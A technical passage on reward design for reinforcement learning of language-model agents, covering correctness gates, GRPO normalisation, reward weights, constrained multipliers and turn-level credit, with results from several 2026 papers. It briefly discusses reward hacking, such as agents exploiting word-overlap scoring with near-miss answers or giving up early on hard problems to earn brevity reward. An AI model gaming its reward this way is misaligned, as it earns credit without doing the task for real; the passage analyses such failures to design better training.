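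The final accuracy is also uncertain. Two evaluations of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, give averages of 30.8% and about 23.1%, and Verma doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The additive agent's 26.8% at step 500 lies between them. The gate may have prevented the later decline, but the book doesn't establish that it made the agent more accurate than the additive agent was at step 500.

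Training on F1 alone does not always collapse, either. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained three search agents this way, and all three were slightly more accurate on average than the versions with a gated search penalty. However, they called the search tool on every question they could have answered from memory.

### What a smooth gate does

GRPO differentiates only the log-probability of the model's tokens, not the reward, so a gate that returns 0 or 1 works as well as a smooth curve. Verma argues that the gate has to be smooth because a hard switch makes the reward discontinuous and gives no gradient to an answer that is almost right. But F1 isn't smooth either, since it jumps whenever a word in the answer changes.

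A smooth gate can still help, because it separates rollouts that a hard switch would score the same. Suppose all four rollouts in a group have an F1 of 0.1, but two have behavioural terms worth 0.2 and two have none. A gate that opens only at an F1 of 1 leaves all four rewards at 0.1, so every advantage is zero. With Verma's gate, the rewards are about 0.11, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10, and the advantages are 1, 1, -1 and -1.

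Those advantages are the same as if all four answers had been perfect. When every rollout in the group has the same F1, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gate, so a gate that is 5% open has the same effect as one that is fully open. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a different gate, which has one value per question. If all rollouts are correct and have equal search cost, any positive value of that gate gives the same ranking and the same direction of update. Verma lists the normalisation changes of Dr. GRPO, which include removing this division, among the agent's repairs. Without the division, the nearly closed gate would produce only a tiny update.

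A smooth gate is weaker because it also rewards behaviour in groups where no answer is right. Agents can easily exploit this when answers are scored by word overlap. If the reference is "University of Cambridge" and the agent answers "University of Oxford", two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67 and the gate is at 0.44, or 60% of its maximum.

### Experiments that change only the gate

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a hard gate in their mathematics experiment by training DeepSeek-R1-7B with two versions of a length reward. The standard version gave 1 for any answer within 4,000 tokens, while the conditional version also required the answer to be correct. All figures are percentages, and the last column is an unweighted average over the five test sets.

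| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, length rewarded if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.9 |
| GDPO, length rewarded if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.3 |

With an unconditional brevity reward, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1, so the model can gain by giving up early on a hard problem. When the brevity reward is gated on correctness, the long correct answer still scores 1 but the short wrong one scores 0. The training curves are consistent with this explanation, since correctness dropped less with the gate at the start of training, while the model was learning to be brief.

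Under GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on why the length limit exists. It would be unacceptable if the system cut off every answer at 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, accuracy rose on AIME but fell on three other tests, and the average didn't change. AIME has only 30 problems, so even the larger gain equals between one and two problems.

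The gate also makes correctness more valuable, since a short correct answer now scores two points more than a short wrong one, rather than one point more. A heavier weight on correctness might have had the same effect. Liu and colleagues tried reducing the weight on length instead, and found that this favoured correctness less reliably than the gate.

A test on a multi-turn task gives a much larger difference. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to read a long document in chunks and rewrite a set of notes after each one. The outcome reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference. Each turn also gets a score, which is the average probability that the same model assigns to the new notes when given only the relevant paragraphs of that chunk. These turn scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper compares three rewards: the turn score multiplied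 by the outcome, the two added together, and the outcome alone. The table gives average scores over seven tests, in per cent.

| Reward | 0.6B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.26 | 40.23 |
| Outcome plus turn score | 19.17 | 37.96 |
| Outcome times turn score | 39.29 | 43.21 |

For both models, adding the turn score to the outcome reward gave worse results than leaving it out, while multiplying the two gave better results. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the extra objective and the different magnitudes of the two rewards. The model could also have earned turn scores easily. When a chunk contains nothing relevant, copying the old notes is probably a high-probability update, and the additive reward gives credit for it even if the notes are useless.

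The gate may not account for the whole drop on the smaller model. In another variant, the team kept the multiplication but left out the rescaling, and both models scored practically zero. The team attributes this to the rewards becoming too weak, but the overall scale of the rewards cancels out when the advantage is computed. Training in this set-up may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the gate, which could partly explain the result of 19.17.

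### Multiplying by the outcome or adding to it

When the outcome is multiplied by a behavioural score, a correct rollout with poor behaviour can get almost no reward. *HaPRL* (2026) multiplies the two to train a visual search agent. This separates good searches from lucky ones when every answer in a group is right, and it saves money because the judge of search quality runs only on correct answers. But a correct answer with a search score of 0 gets the same reward as a wrong one. The same happens to the lowest-scoring turn in *TAMTRL*.

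Cheng and colleagues avoid this by starting every correct answer at 1 and adding behavioural terms to it. Their agent can answer directly or search first. If it searches and is right, the reward is

$$r = 1 + \lambda\,d\,(1-b) - \eta\,c$$

where $b$ estimates how likely the model is to know the answer without searching, $d$ estimates whether deleting the retrieved passages would change the answer, and $c$ is 1 if the agent searched more than once. Both estimates come from small predictors that read the model's internal activations. A correct direct answer earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to $b$. Wrong answers get a fixed reward below $1-\eta$, and invalid outputs get less still, so every correct answer outranks every wrong one.

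This reward contains two gates. Correctness controls all the behavioural terms, and the factor $(1-b)$ reduces the credit for using evidence when the model didn't need any. When Cheng and colleagues removed only $(1-b)$, exact-match accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that need several facts, fell from 36.8% to 34.7% for a 3B model and from 47.5% to 44.4% for a 7B model. Both models also searched more. Shuffling the factor's values among questions gave slightly worse results than removing it. These figures average four training runs, which makes them better evidence than most in this area, but they don't test the correctness gate, which was in place throughout.

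### Penalties behind a gate

Verma's gate applies to the penalties as well as the grounding bonus, so a wrong answer with an F1 of 0 gets a reward of 0 even if the agent made five duplicate searches and a malformed call. A group of such failures gives the agent no training signal against this behaviour. A correct answer, by contrast, has nearly three-quarters of each penalty deducted from its reward. If the penalties exceed the grounding bonus by more than about 1.08, improving a nearly perfect answer lowers the reward.

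However, there is a good reason to penalise searches only when the final answer is correct. An agent may fail because it searched too little, and penalising the searches it did make pushes it further in the wrong direction. Tang and colleagues saw something like this in a preliminary run. A fixed penalty on searches made the agent less accurate than training on the outcome alone did. The agent's searching fell sharply, and training collapsed around step 250.

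Their own method penalises only correct answers, and only for searches that seem unnecessary. For each question, the model makes four attempts with search disabled and four with search available. If at least two attempts succeed without search, each search reduces the reward by 0.05. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies to searches beyond the fewest used in any of those successes. Otherwise there is no penalty. The penalty begins only after training on F1 alone has stopped improving validation results. Each cell below gives average accuracy in per cent and then searches per question, over seven test sets.

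| Model | Outcome only | *SAAS* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 / 2.26 | 45.8 / 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 / 2.94 | 48.7 / 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 / 2.21 | 52.8 / 1.25 |

The method removes between 43% and 67% of searches and lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Tang and colleagues never removed the gate on its own, so its contribution to these results is unknown. When they kept the gate but removed the initial stage of outcome-only training, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, so the gate alone didn't protect early learning. Early successes probably come mostly from questions that the model can answer from memory, where the search penalty teaches it to avoid searching before it has learned to search well.

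A gated penalty can also give a slightly worse answer a higher reward near the threshold. In *SAAS*, a perfect answer after five unnecessary searches receives a reward of 0.75. If the agent adds an extra word to a two-word answer, F1 falls to 0.8, but the penalty no longer applies, so the reward rises to 0.8. A penalty this small probably does little harm, but a larger one could encourage slightly wrong answers.

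Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, divide the components differently. Their deep-search agent gets a bonus for making tool calls, because its search engine is sensitive to wording and often needs many attempts. The bonus is inside the gate and the penalties for bad format and repetition are outside it:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15)\,R_{\text{acc}} - P_{\text{format}} - P_{\text{repetition}}$$

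$N$ is the number of tool calls, and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 0.9 times a judge's grade of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A final step clips the total to a fixed range. The bonus can add at most 15%, too little to lift an answer above one with the next higher grade. A wrong answer gets no bonus but is still penalised for malformed output.

This division makes sense because a malformed call is never useful, so penalising it on failures can't discourage something the task requires, whereas an additional search might be what the agent needs. But the experiments don't test the gate, since the ablations vary only how much of the search history the model can see. The bonus also can't explain all of the agent's persistence, because it stops growing at 30 calls and the trained agent averages 54.9.

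*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) applies the gate to the advantage instead of the reward. It penalises individual messages that contain errors such as invalid or repeated tool calls. A penalty can cancel or reverse a message's positive advantage but never alters a negative one. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the errors in a successful rollout, and a failed rollout keeps its full negative signal.

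### How often the gate can open

If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 7.7% at a success rate of 1%, and 94.2% at 30%. These figures overstate how often a gated bonus matters, because it can only change the advantages when at least two rollouts succeed and differ in behaviour. If exactly one of the eight succeeds and the failures all score 0, the success gets an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 2, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

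| Success rate | Groups of eight with a success | Groups of eight with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 18.7% |
| 30% | 94.2% | 74.5% |

The calculation assumes equally hard tasks and a pass-or-fail outcome. At a success rate of 1%, a gated bonus for asking could affect about one group in 370. An independent bonus affects every group in which some rollouts ask and others don't. This is why the ask-before-coding model could learn to ask even though its measured correctness never changed.

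When a gate is closed, any damage comes from the reward terms left outside it, such as the efficiency term in the first ask-before-coding reward. *TAMTRL* has no such term, and its smaller model rose from 0% to 42% on HotpotQA, the source of its training questions, after training with the gated reward. Wang and colleagues also used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops groups whose rollouts all have the same outcome, so the few early successes could drive the first updates.

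When success is too rare even for that, the designer may have to reward behaviour independently of the outcome. *RLVP* warns that most learned dense rewards are fragile under optimisation and favours checks that a program can verify. To limit the same risk, *My FAULT* (2026) keeps the final outcome as the trusted signal and adds credit for individual steps, but bounds that credit and fits its size to outcomes.

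Rewarding good behaviour regardless of the result is also right when the behaviour has value of its own, as finding the correct evidence does for the clinical curators described earlier. The ungated reward in that study compared the supervisor's calls with expert records, which makes it much harder to game than a reward that counts searches or measures word overlap.

### Raising the success rate first

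Verma recommends gating to counter reward hacking, but not when the model cannot yet do the task. In that case, the book suggests using partial credit, supervised fine-tuning or a curriculum before adding the gate.

If the gate uses a partial score, an attempt that partly succeeds can still earn behavioural reward. For example, the gate could use the share of tests passed, which worked well as an outcome reward in the software-repair experiment. The partial score has to reflect real progress, as passing five of ten tests usually does. Word overlap is a poor score when the task is to name a university, because a wrong answer can share two words with the right one.

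Supervised fine-tuning on successful examples can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. In Wang and colleagues' baseline, it raised the smaller model's success rate on HotpotQA from 0% to 34%. At that rate, 97% of groups of eight would contain a success and 82% would contain at least two. The researchers didn't then train this model with the gated reward, so the benefit of combining supervised fine-tuning with that reward is untested.

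Easier tasks have the same effect without changing the model. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which trained a small model on both outcome and turn-level rewards, kept only tasks with short rollouts and a relatively high pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. This is also the chance that a gate can open in a group of eight. The paper reports more stable training and larger gains than with harder or longer tasks.

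But easy tasks may not require the behaviour the designer wants to teach. If one search is always enough, a gated reward can teach the agent to search once but not to recover from a failed query. A curriculum addresses this by adding harder tasks as the success rate rises. Another option is to start with a bonus that doesn't depend on the outcome, then gradually remove it once successes are common enough for the outcome reward to guide training.

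## How should the weights be set, and should they change during training?

A bonus needs a weight whether it is permanent or phased out, and the weight determines how much of one reward component makes up for a lack of another. Designers can work out many of these trade-offs before training starts. Changing the weights during training can help when the right trade-off is hard to guess, but the published gains over simple fixed rules are mostly small.

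### Weights as exchange rates

In the ask-before-coding reward, a guess that passed every test earned the same as a question followed by code that passed no tests. Suppose the designer wants a guess that passes every test to earn more than any rollout that asks first and passes fewer than half. If correctness has weight $c$, the guess earns $c - 0.4$ and the other rollout earns less than $0.5c + 0.6$. The guess is certain to earn more only if $c$ is at least 2, twice the weight in the Amazon run.

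To check a whole reward, the designer can write down a few complete rollouts, rank them by preference and see whether their total rewards give the same ranking. The rollouts should include cases such as a long, tidy failure and a short, untidy success, because rewards for single actions add up and could give the failure a higher total.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared rewards for agents that have to finish a task within a budget of steps, tokens or tool calls. Three of the rewards rank the same four rollouts differently:

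| Reward | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success over budget | Failure over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Rate, at its highest price | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |

Rate's penalty for going over budget changes during training. Lamb and colleagues capped it at 1 so that a success that goes over budget never scores below a failure that stays within it. Gate-Neg scores the failure higher, and agents trained with it generally kept to their budgets most often. But they solved fewer tasks within budget. Their success rate trailed the best method at each budget by 6.0 points on average, compared with 3.3 for Gate.

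This check is reliable only when the algorithm adds the components before normalising them. GDPO divides each component by its spread within the group, so the ranking of two rollouts can reverse from one group to another even if each rollout's scores stay the same.

A weight also sets how much chance of success is worth giving up for a behaviour, as the heavier behavioural weight in *ProMMSearchAgent* showed.

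### Halving a weight with little effect

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how sensitive a model is to such a change. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, keeping the weight for a correct answer at 1 and trying four weights for staying within 4,000 tokens. They also repeated this with the length reward gated on correctness. Each table cell gives accuracy on the AIME problems, then the share of answers over the limit, both in per cent. Before training, accuracy was 55.4 per cent and 85.6 per cent of answers were over the limit.

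| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Without the gate, cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by less than one percentage point. The share clearly rose only at 0.25, where at least 95% of answers still stayed within the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being an easier objective than correctness. Their 1.5B model reached a nearly full length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness dipped.

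The exchange rate suggests a second reason. With a length weight of $w$, staying within the limit raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than $w$. That threshold is 100 percentage points at a weight of 1.0, which no loss can exceed, 50 at 0.5 and 25 at 0.25. Bringing nearly all the AIME answers under the limit lowered GRPO's accuracy by only about five points on average, so on most problems a short answer had the higher expected reward at every weight tested. A designer willing to give up at most five points of accuracy for a short answer should start near 0.05.

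Under GRPO, however, lowering the weight on the length penalty doesn't reduce the pressure to be brief on the hardest problems, where every answer in a group is wrong and only length varies.

The gate makes the weight matter more because the expected length reward then depends on the chance of being right. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time with a short answer and 40% of the time with a long one, the long answer has an expected reward of 0.40. The short answer is better at a weight of 0.5, where its expected reward is 0.45, but worse at a weight of 0.25, where it is 0.375. Liu and colleagues describe the gated results as more predictable. That is true of GRPO, but under GDPO nearly all of the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

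### What no weighted sum selects

A weighted sum of rewards cannot represent every preference. Suppose an assistant can learn one of three ways of answering, scored from 0 to 1 on usefulness and on caution. The first scores (1, 0) in every conversation, the second (0, 1) and the third (0.4, 0.4). With weight $w$ on usefulness and $1-w$ on caution, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. The larger of the first two is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third, even if the designer prefers it.

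This doesn't matter to a designer who cares only about average scores. Using the first style in half of the conversations and the second in the other half gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), better than the third style on both. But every conversation then completely lacks one of the two qualities. Someone who needs both qualities in every conversation would prefer the third style, and changing the weights during training doesn't help, because a weighted sum never ranks that style first.

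The remedy is to combine the two scores within each rollout by taking their minimum or their product. The minimum is 0 for the first two styles and 0.4 for the third, and the product is 0, 0 and 0.16. The trainer has to compute either one for each conversation, because the product of the average scores would favour the half-and-half mixture (0.25 against 0.16). Multiplication has the drawbacks described earlier for gates.

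### Why a component can get worse as the total rises

Even when good weights exist, one component can decline while the total improves. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference and derive a condition for it. They consider a small update that raises the combined score $s$ while staying close to the current model. It multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For small $\eta$, responses with above-average scores become slightly more likely and the rest slightly less. The average of component $r_m$ then changes by

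$$\Delta r_m = \eta\,\text{E}\left[\text{Cov}(r_m, s)\right] + O(\eta^2)$$

where the covariance is taken over the model's responses to one prompt and the expectation over prompts. To first order, a component improves if responses that score well on it also tend to have a high total. For a weighted sum, a large weight on a component that opposes $r_m$ can make this covariance negative, as in the correlation formula given earlier.

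For example, suppose half of a model's answers are thorough, scoring 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and half are curt, scoring 0.6 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. If both weights are 1, a thorough answer totals 1 and a curt answer totals 1.6, and the covariance between accuracy and the total is -0.06. Training makes curt answers more common until the average total has risen from 1.3 to 1.6 and average accuracy has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. Raising the accuracy weight above 2.5 would make thorough answers more common instead.

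Lu and Jiang tested nine existing ways of combining rewards, plus their own, for interference. Their main test used competition mathematics with three pass-or-fail rewards, for accuracy, clear step-by-step structure and conciseness. Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the component that declined. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used Qwen3-1.7B-Base with fixed equal weights. The same reward can therefore cause interference in one model but not in another.

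The 1.5B base model reached a final accuracy of 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone, compared with 35.9% when trained on all three rewards with equal weights. This is good evidence that the added rewards lowered accuracy. But the conciseness reward was unusually aggressive. It rewarded any answer shorter than the running average of all training answers so far, so the threshold kept falling as the model's answers got shorter. Average length fell from 989 tokens to 113. A fixed limit might have reduced accuracy much less at the same weight.

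The covariance predicted changes in the scores only some of the time. In a test of following instructions, the helpfulness score had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of prompts, and it ended slightly below its starting value. But in mathematics, accuracy fell from its peak of about 50% to 36% with almost no negative covariances. In news summaries, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 with negative covariances on only 1.9% of prompts. The law describes one small, idealised step on the training prompts. A real update changes parameters that all responses share, and its effects on new problems over hundreds of steps can differ.

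### Raising the weight of a lagging component

Lu and Jiang's controller, COVER, adjusts the weights by this covariance. After each batch it computes how strongly each component covaries with the weight that the update gives each response, which is the advantage after clipping. It keeps a moving average $\bar c_m$ of the result, compares it with a target $c_m^*$ chosen by the designer, and updates the component's weight $\lambda_m$:

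$$\log \lambda_m \leftarrow \log \lambda_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\ c_m^* - \bar c_m)$$

If the average is below the target, the component's weight goes up. Otherwise it stays the same, although its share of the total falls when another weight rises.

The main test varied the target for accuracy on the 1.5B base model, with three runs per setting. The first row uses fixed, equal weights.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak, in points | Tokens per answer |
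|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 35.2% | 15.8 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 38.3% | 11.7 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 | 189 |

The highest target raised final accuracy by 7.7 points and made answers longer. However, the measured covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so COVER could not reach targets of 0.20 or above and raised the accuracy weight at every step rather than adjusting it in response to the model. With targets in the normal range, where it could respond to the model, it did no better than equal weights. The mathematics tests don't include a run with a fixed accuracy weight of, say, 60%, which would show whether adaptation contributed anything.

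Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights in the instruction-following test. COVER satisfied 71.4% of the instructions, while its average weights, held fixed, satisfied 67.6%. Equal weights satisfied 69.3%, but results varied enough between runs that the difference from COVER could be due to chance. But COVER scored lower on helpfulness than its fixed average did (0.729 against 0.764).

On short Python programs, a single run with COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14.1 points to 9.0, again with some loss of conciseness. COVER did not stop the collapse in summary coverage, which fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, before the weights had changed much. All these results come from REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, without its clipping rule. When Lu and Jiang repeated the mathematics test under GRPO, COVER only matched fixed equal weights on every model, including the two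 that suffered interference.

COVER requires choosing covariance targets instead of weights, and these targets are hard to set in advance because they have no everyday meaning. The best target was 0.40 for the 1.5B model. For a 7B model, 0.10 was the only target that both reliably reduced the fall and ended above equal weights.

### Choosing a rate and letting training find the weight

It is often easier to say how frequently a failure is acceptable than what it should cost. An airline might accept guesses on 5% of ambiguous requests without having any idea whether a guess should cost 0.2 or 2 points. Constrained optimisation starts from the rate. The model maximises the outcome reward minus $\lambda C$, where $C$ is 1 if the rollout breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and the multiplier $\lambda$ changes after each batch:

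$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda (v - d)\right)$$

Here $v$ is the measured share of violations and $d$ is the permitted share. With a step size $\eta_\lambda$ of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.175 per update when the model guesses on 40% of requests. If guesses fall to 3%, the multiplier declines by 0.01 per update, which gradually gives the outcome reward more relative weight again.

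Constrained optimisation is much older than language models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and colleagues applied it to composite reward models in training from human feedback. They set thresholds for individual components and used multipliers to keep the model from over-optimising any of them.

Girgis and colleagues adapted the method to GRPO by normalising each component separately, as GDPO does, and then applying the multipliers. If the trainer instead adds the penalty to the reward before normalising, a larger multiplier also raises the group's standard deviation, which reduces the influence of the outcome in every group where violations vary. The penalty also loses influence as the model approaches its target, because rare violations have a small standard deviation. In a small grid world, where an agent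 had to reach a goal while touching lava and running low on battery at most 1% of the time, normalising separately made training more stable than adding the penalty before normalising. Girgis and colleagues also report better compliance in simulated driving and mathematics, with equal or higher task performance.

A multiplier still can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears. If all rollouts in every group guess, $C$ is a dead component, and $\lambda$ keeps rising without affecting the update. When a rollout does ask a question, $\lambda$ can be large enough to outweigh the rest of the reward.

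Lamb and colleagues' work on budgets is the closest test for multi-turn agents. They trained four- and nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python code for simulated apps. The agent sees its total and remaining budget at every turn. One method, Rate, learns a separate penalty for each budget size, because with a single pooled rate the model could break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. A second method, Dual, combines a learned penalty of at most 0.5 with another that grows with the overspend, also up to 0.5.

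The table shows how far each method's success within budget fell below the best method's at the same budget, averaged over eight experiments.

| Reward | Learned price | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Yes | 2.92 |
| Gate | No | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | No | 6.00 |
| Rate | Yes | 7.46 |
| Charge for size of overspend only | No | 14.01 |

Dual did much better than either of its two penalties alone. The penalty based on the size of the overrun subtracts only 0.05 from the reward for a rollout that is 10% over budget, which is too little to deter small overruns. The learned penalty is the same for any overrun, so on its own it gives an agent already over budget no reason to stop. Yet Gate, which gives no reward to a rollout over budget, came within half a point of Dual without learning a penalty. Most of these comparisons use one training seed, so the order of the top methods is uncertain.

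A designer using multipliers has to specify a violation that a program can detect, a permitted rate, a step size and usually a cap. The cap protects the ranking of rollouts, but the multiplier may reach the cap while the model is still exceeding the permitted rate, so meeting that rate is not guaranteed. Lamb and colleagues note that a strict budget still needs a hard cutoff. In Lu and Jiang's instruction-following test, a multiplier method had the highest instruction-following rate (75.5%) but a conciseness score of only 0.58, below the required 0.85.

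The constraint also has to apply to each conversation to select the third answering style from the earlier example, for instance by counting a violation whenever either score falls below 0.4 in a conversation. A floor of 0.4 on average caution doesn't select that style, because using the first style 60% of the time and the second 40% gives average scores of (0.6, 0.4), which meet the floor.

The designer can also swap the roles of the components. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method that minimises answer length and treats accuracy as the constraint. The multiplier on the accuracy constraint rises when accuracy drops more than a set tolerance below that of a reference model. This suits a trainer who already has an accurate model and wants to make it cheaper to run, since the trainer can directly set how much accuracy loss to tolerate.

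### Removing auxiliary rewards over time

Some behavioural rewards are needed only until the model has discovered what the behaviour is good for. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, used two of these to train an orchestrator, a model that can divide a task among sub-agents working in parallel. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

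The first term rewards starting sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to end up doing everything itself. Rewarding that alone would encourage it to start many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so the second term rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The last term scores the result of the whole task. Moonshot reduced both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, leaving only the last term.

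Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose smoothly during training, which is consistent with a successful schedule but doesn't show how much the schedule contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses the design as its main worked example but judges that Moonshot has published too little about the optimiser, data and ablations for anyone to reproduce it. The film-trailer agents described earlier offer a more direct comparison, since phasing out the process reward improved their score on the longest task. Gradually reducing a reward can also fail, as it did with a prediction reward discussed in the next section.

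Whether a reward's effect fades as its weight is lowered depends on the algorithm. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so halving $\lambda_1$ halves the contribution of the reward it weights. Standard GRPO does divide by the group's standard deviation, so in groups that tie on the outcome, a bonus keeps its full effect until its weight reaches zero. A trainer who wants a gradual fade can drop the division or use the standard deviation of the whole batch.

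Moonshot also alternates rewards instead of fading them. Models trained under a rigid token budget had learned to cut their reasoning short and couldn't make use of a larger budget. Its Toggle method therefore switches between two phases every few updates. In one phase, a correct answer counts only if it stays within a token budget for that problem, but the budget applies only where the model's average accuracy is above a threshold. The other phase has no such budget. Toggle shortened the output of an earlier Kimi model by 25% to 30% with little change in performance. It requires an accuracy threshold, a phase length and a rule for setting budgets. Moonshot bases the budgets on the lengths of correct answers at the start of training.

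To fade out a reward, the designer has to choose its starting weight, when to start reducing it and how quickly. It is safer to start the reduction based on a measured success rate than on a step count. The designer also has to be sure that the rewarded behaviour is only a means to the outcome. In the medical genetics study, training on the outcome alone rarely produced the right set of calls, so a reward for those calls should probably keep its weight until training ends.

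## Which turn should receive each reward?

A weight sets how much a reward counts, but not which of the model's actions it reinforces. GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, so a wrong answer also lowers the advantage of a good search that came before it. Turn-level credit assignment can give each turn its own advantage. Zhang's survey counts 56 core methods for assigning credit in language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Finer credit assignment has usually improved results, although few experiments isolate its effect. Training can still collapse if a reward is badly scaled, as happened with a set of agents trained on household tasks.

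### A good search before a wrong answer

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant what it costs to check a surfboard. The assistant searches twice and then answers. The first search gets a reward of 1 if it finds the fee. The second search never finds anything new, so it gets 0. The answer gets 1 if it is right.

| Rollout | First search | Answer | Whole rollout, outcome only | Whole rollout, rewards added | Turn 1 alone | Turn 3 alone |
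|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds the fee, answers correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| B: finds the fee, answers wrongly | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| C: finds nothing, guesses correctly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| D: finds nothing, guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | -1 | -1.41 | -1 | -1 |

The last four columns are advantages. With the outcome reward alone, B's good search gets -1 and C's useless searches get 1. The two searches that found the fee get 1 and -1, which cancel, so on balance the model doesn't learn from this group to find the fee. Adding the search reward to the total gives everything in B an advantage of zero, so training neither encourages the good search nor discourages the wrong answer. Normalising the rewards for turns 1 and 3 separately, and applying each only to its own turn, encourages B's search and discourages its answer.

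Separating the rewards completely goes too far, though, because the search turn's reward would then not depend on the answer. The model could learn searches that score well but don't help it answer.

### Crediting a turn for what follows

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, propose a compromise called MT-GRPO (multi-turn GRPO). At each turn before the last, the algorithm samples several actions from the same point in the conversation and normalises their rewards, which gives a turn advantage $A^I$. It normalises the final outcomes in the usual way to get $A^O$. In a task with $K$ turns, every token in turn $k$ of rollout $i$ then receives

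$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^I_{i,l} + \alpha^{K-k} A^O_i$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later results count. A turn gets credit for its own reward and for what follows, but none for what came before. With $\alpha = 0.5$, B's first search gets 1 + 0 - 0.25 = 0.75, its repeated search gets -0.5 and its wrong answer gets -1.

The number of rollouts grows exponentially with the number of turns. With $G$ actions at each turn, it is $G^{K-1}$, so groups of eight need 64 rollouts for three turns and 4,096 for five. (The surfboard example needs only four because the second search always earns 0.) Every rollout must also have the same number of turns. Branching is even harder when actions change something outside the conversation, such as a booking system, because, as Zhang points out, feeding the same text back to a model does not restore that environment. GiGPO,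 a method that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids branching by comparing actions from rollouts that happen to reach the same state.

Wei and colleagues tested MT-GRPO on a task with only two turns, where it needs no extra rollouts. A seven-billion-parameter model made one Wikipedia search and then answered a trivia question. The search turn earned 0.2 for a valid call and 0.5 if the results contained the answer. A final answer that matched exactly earned 1. There were smaller rewards for format and for including the right answer in a longer response.

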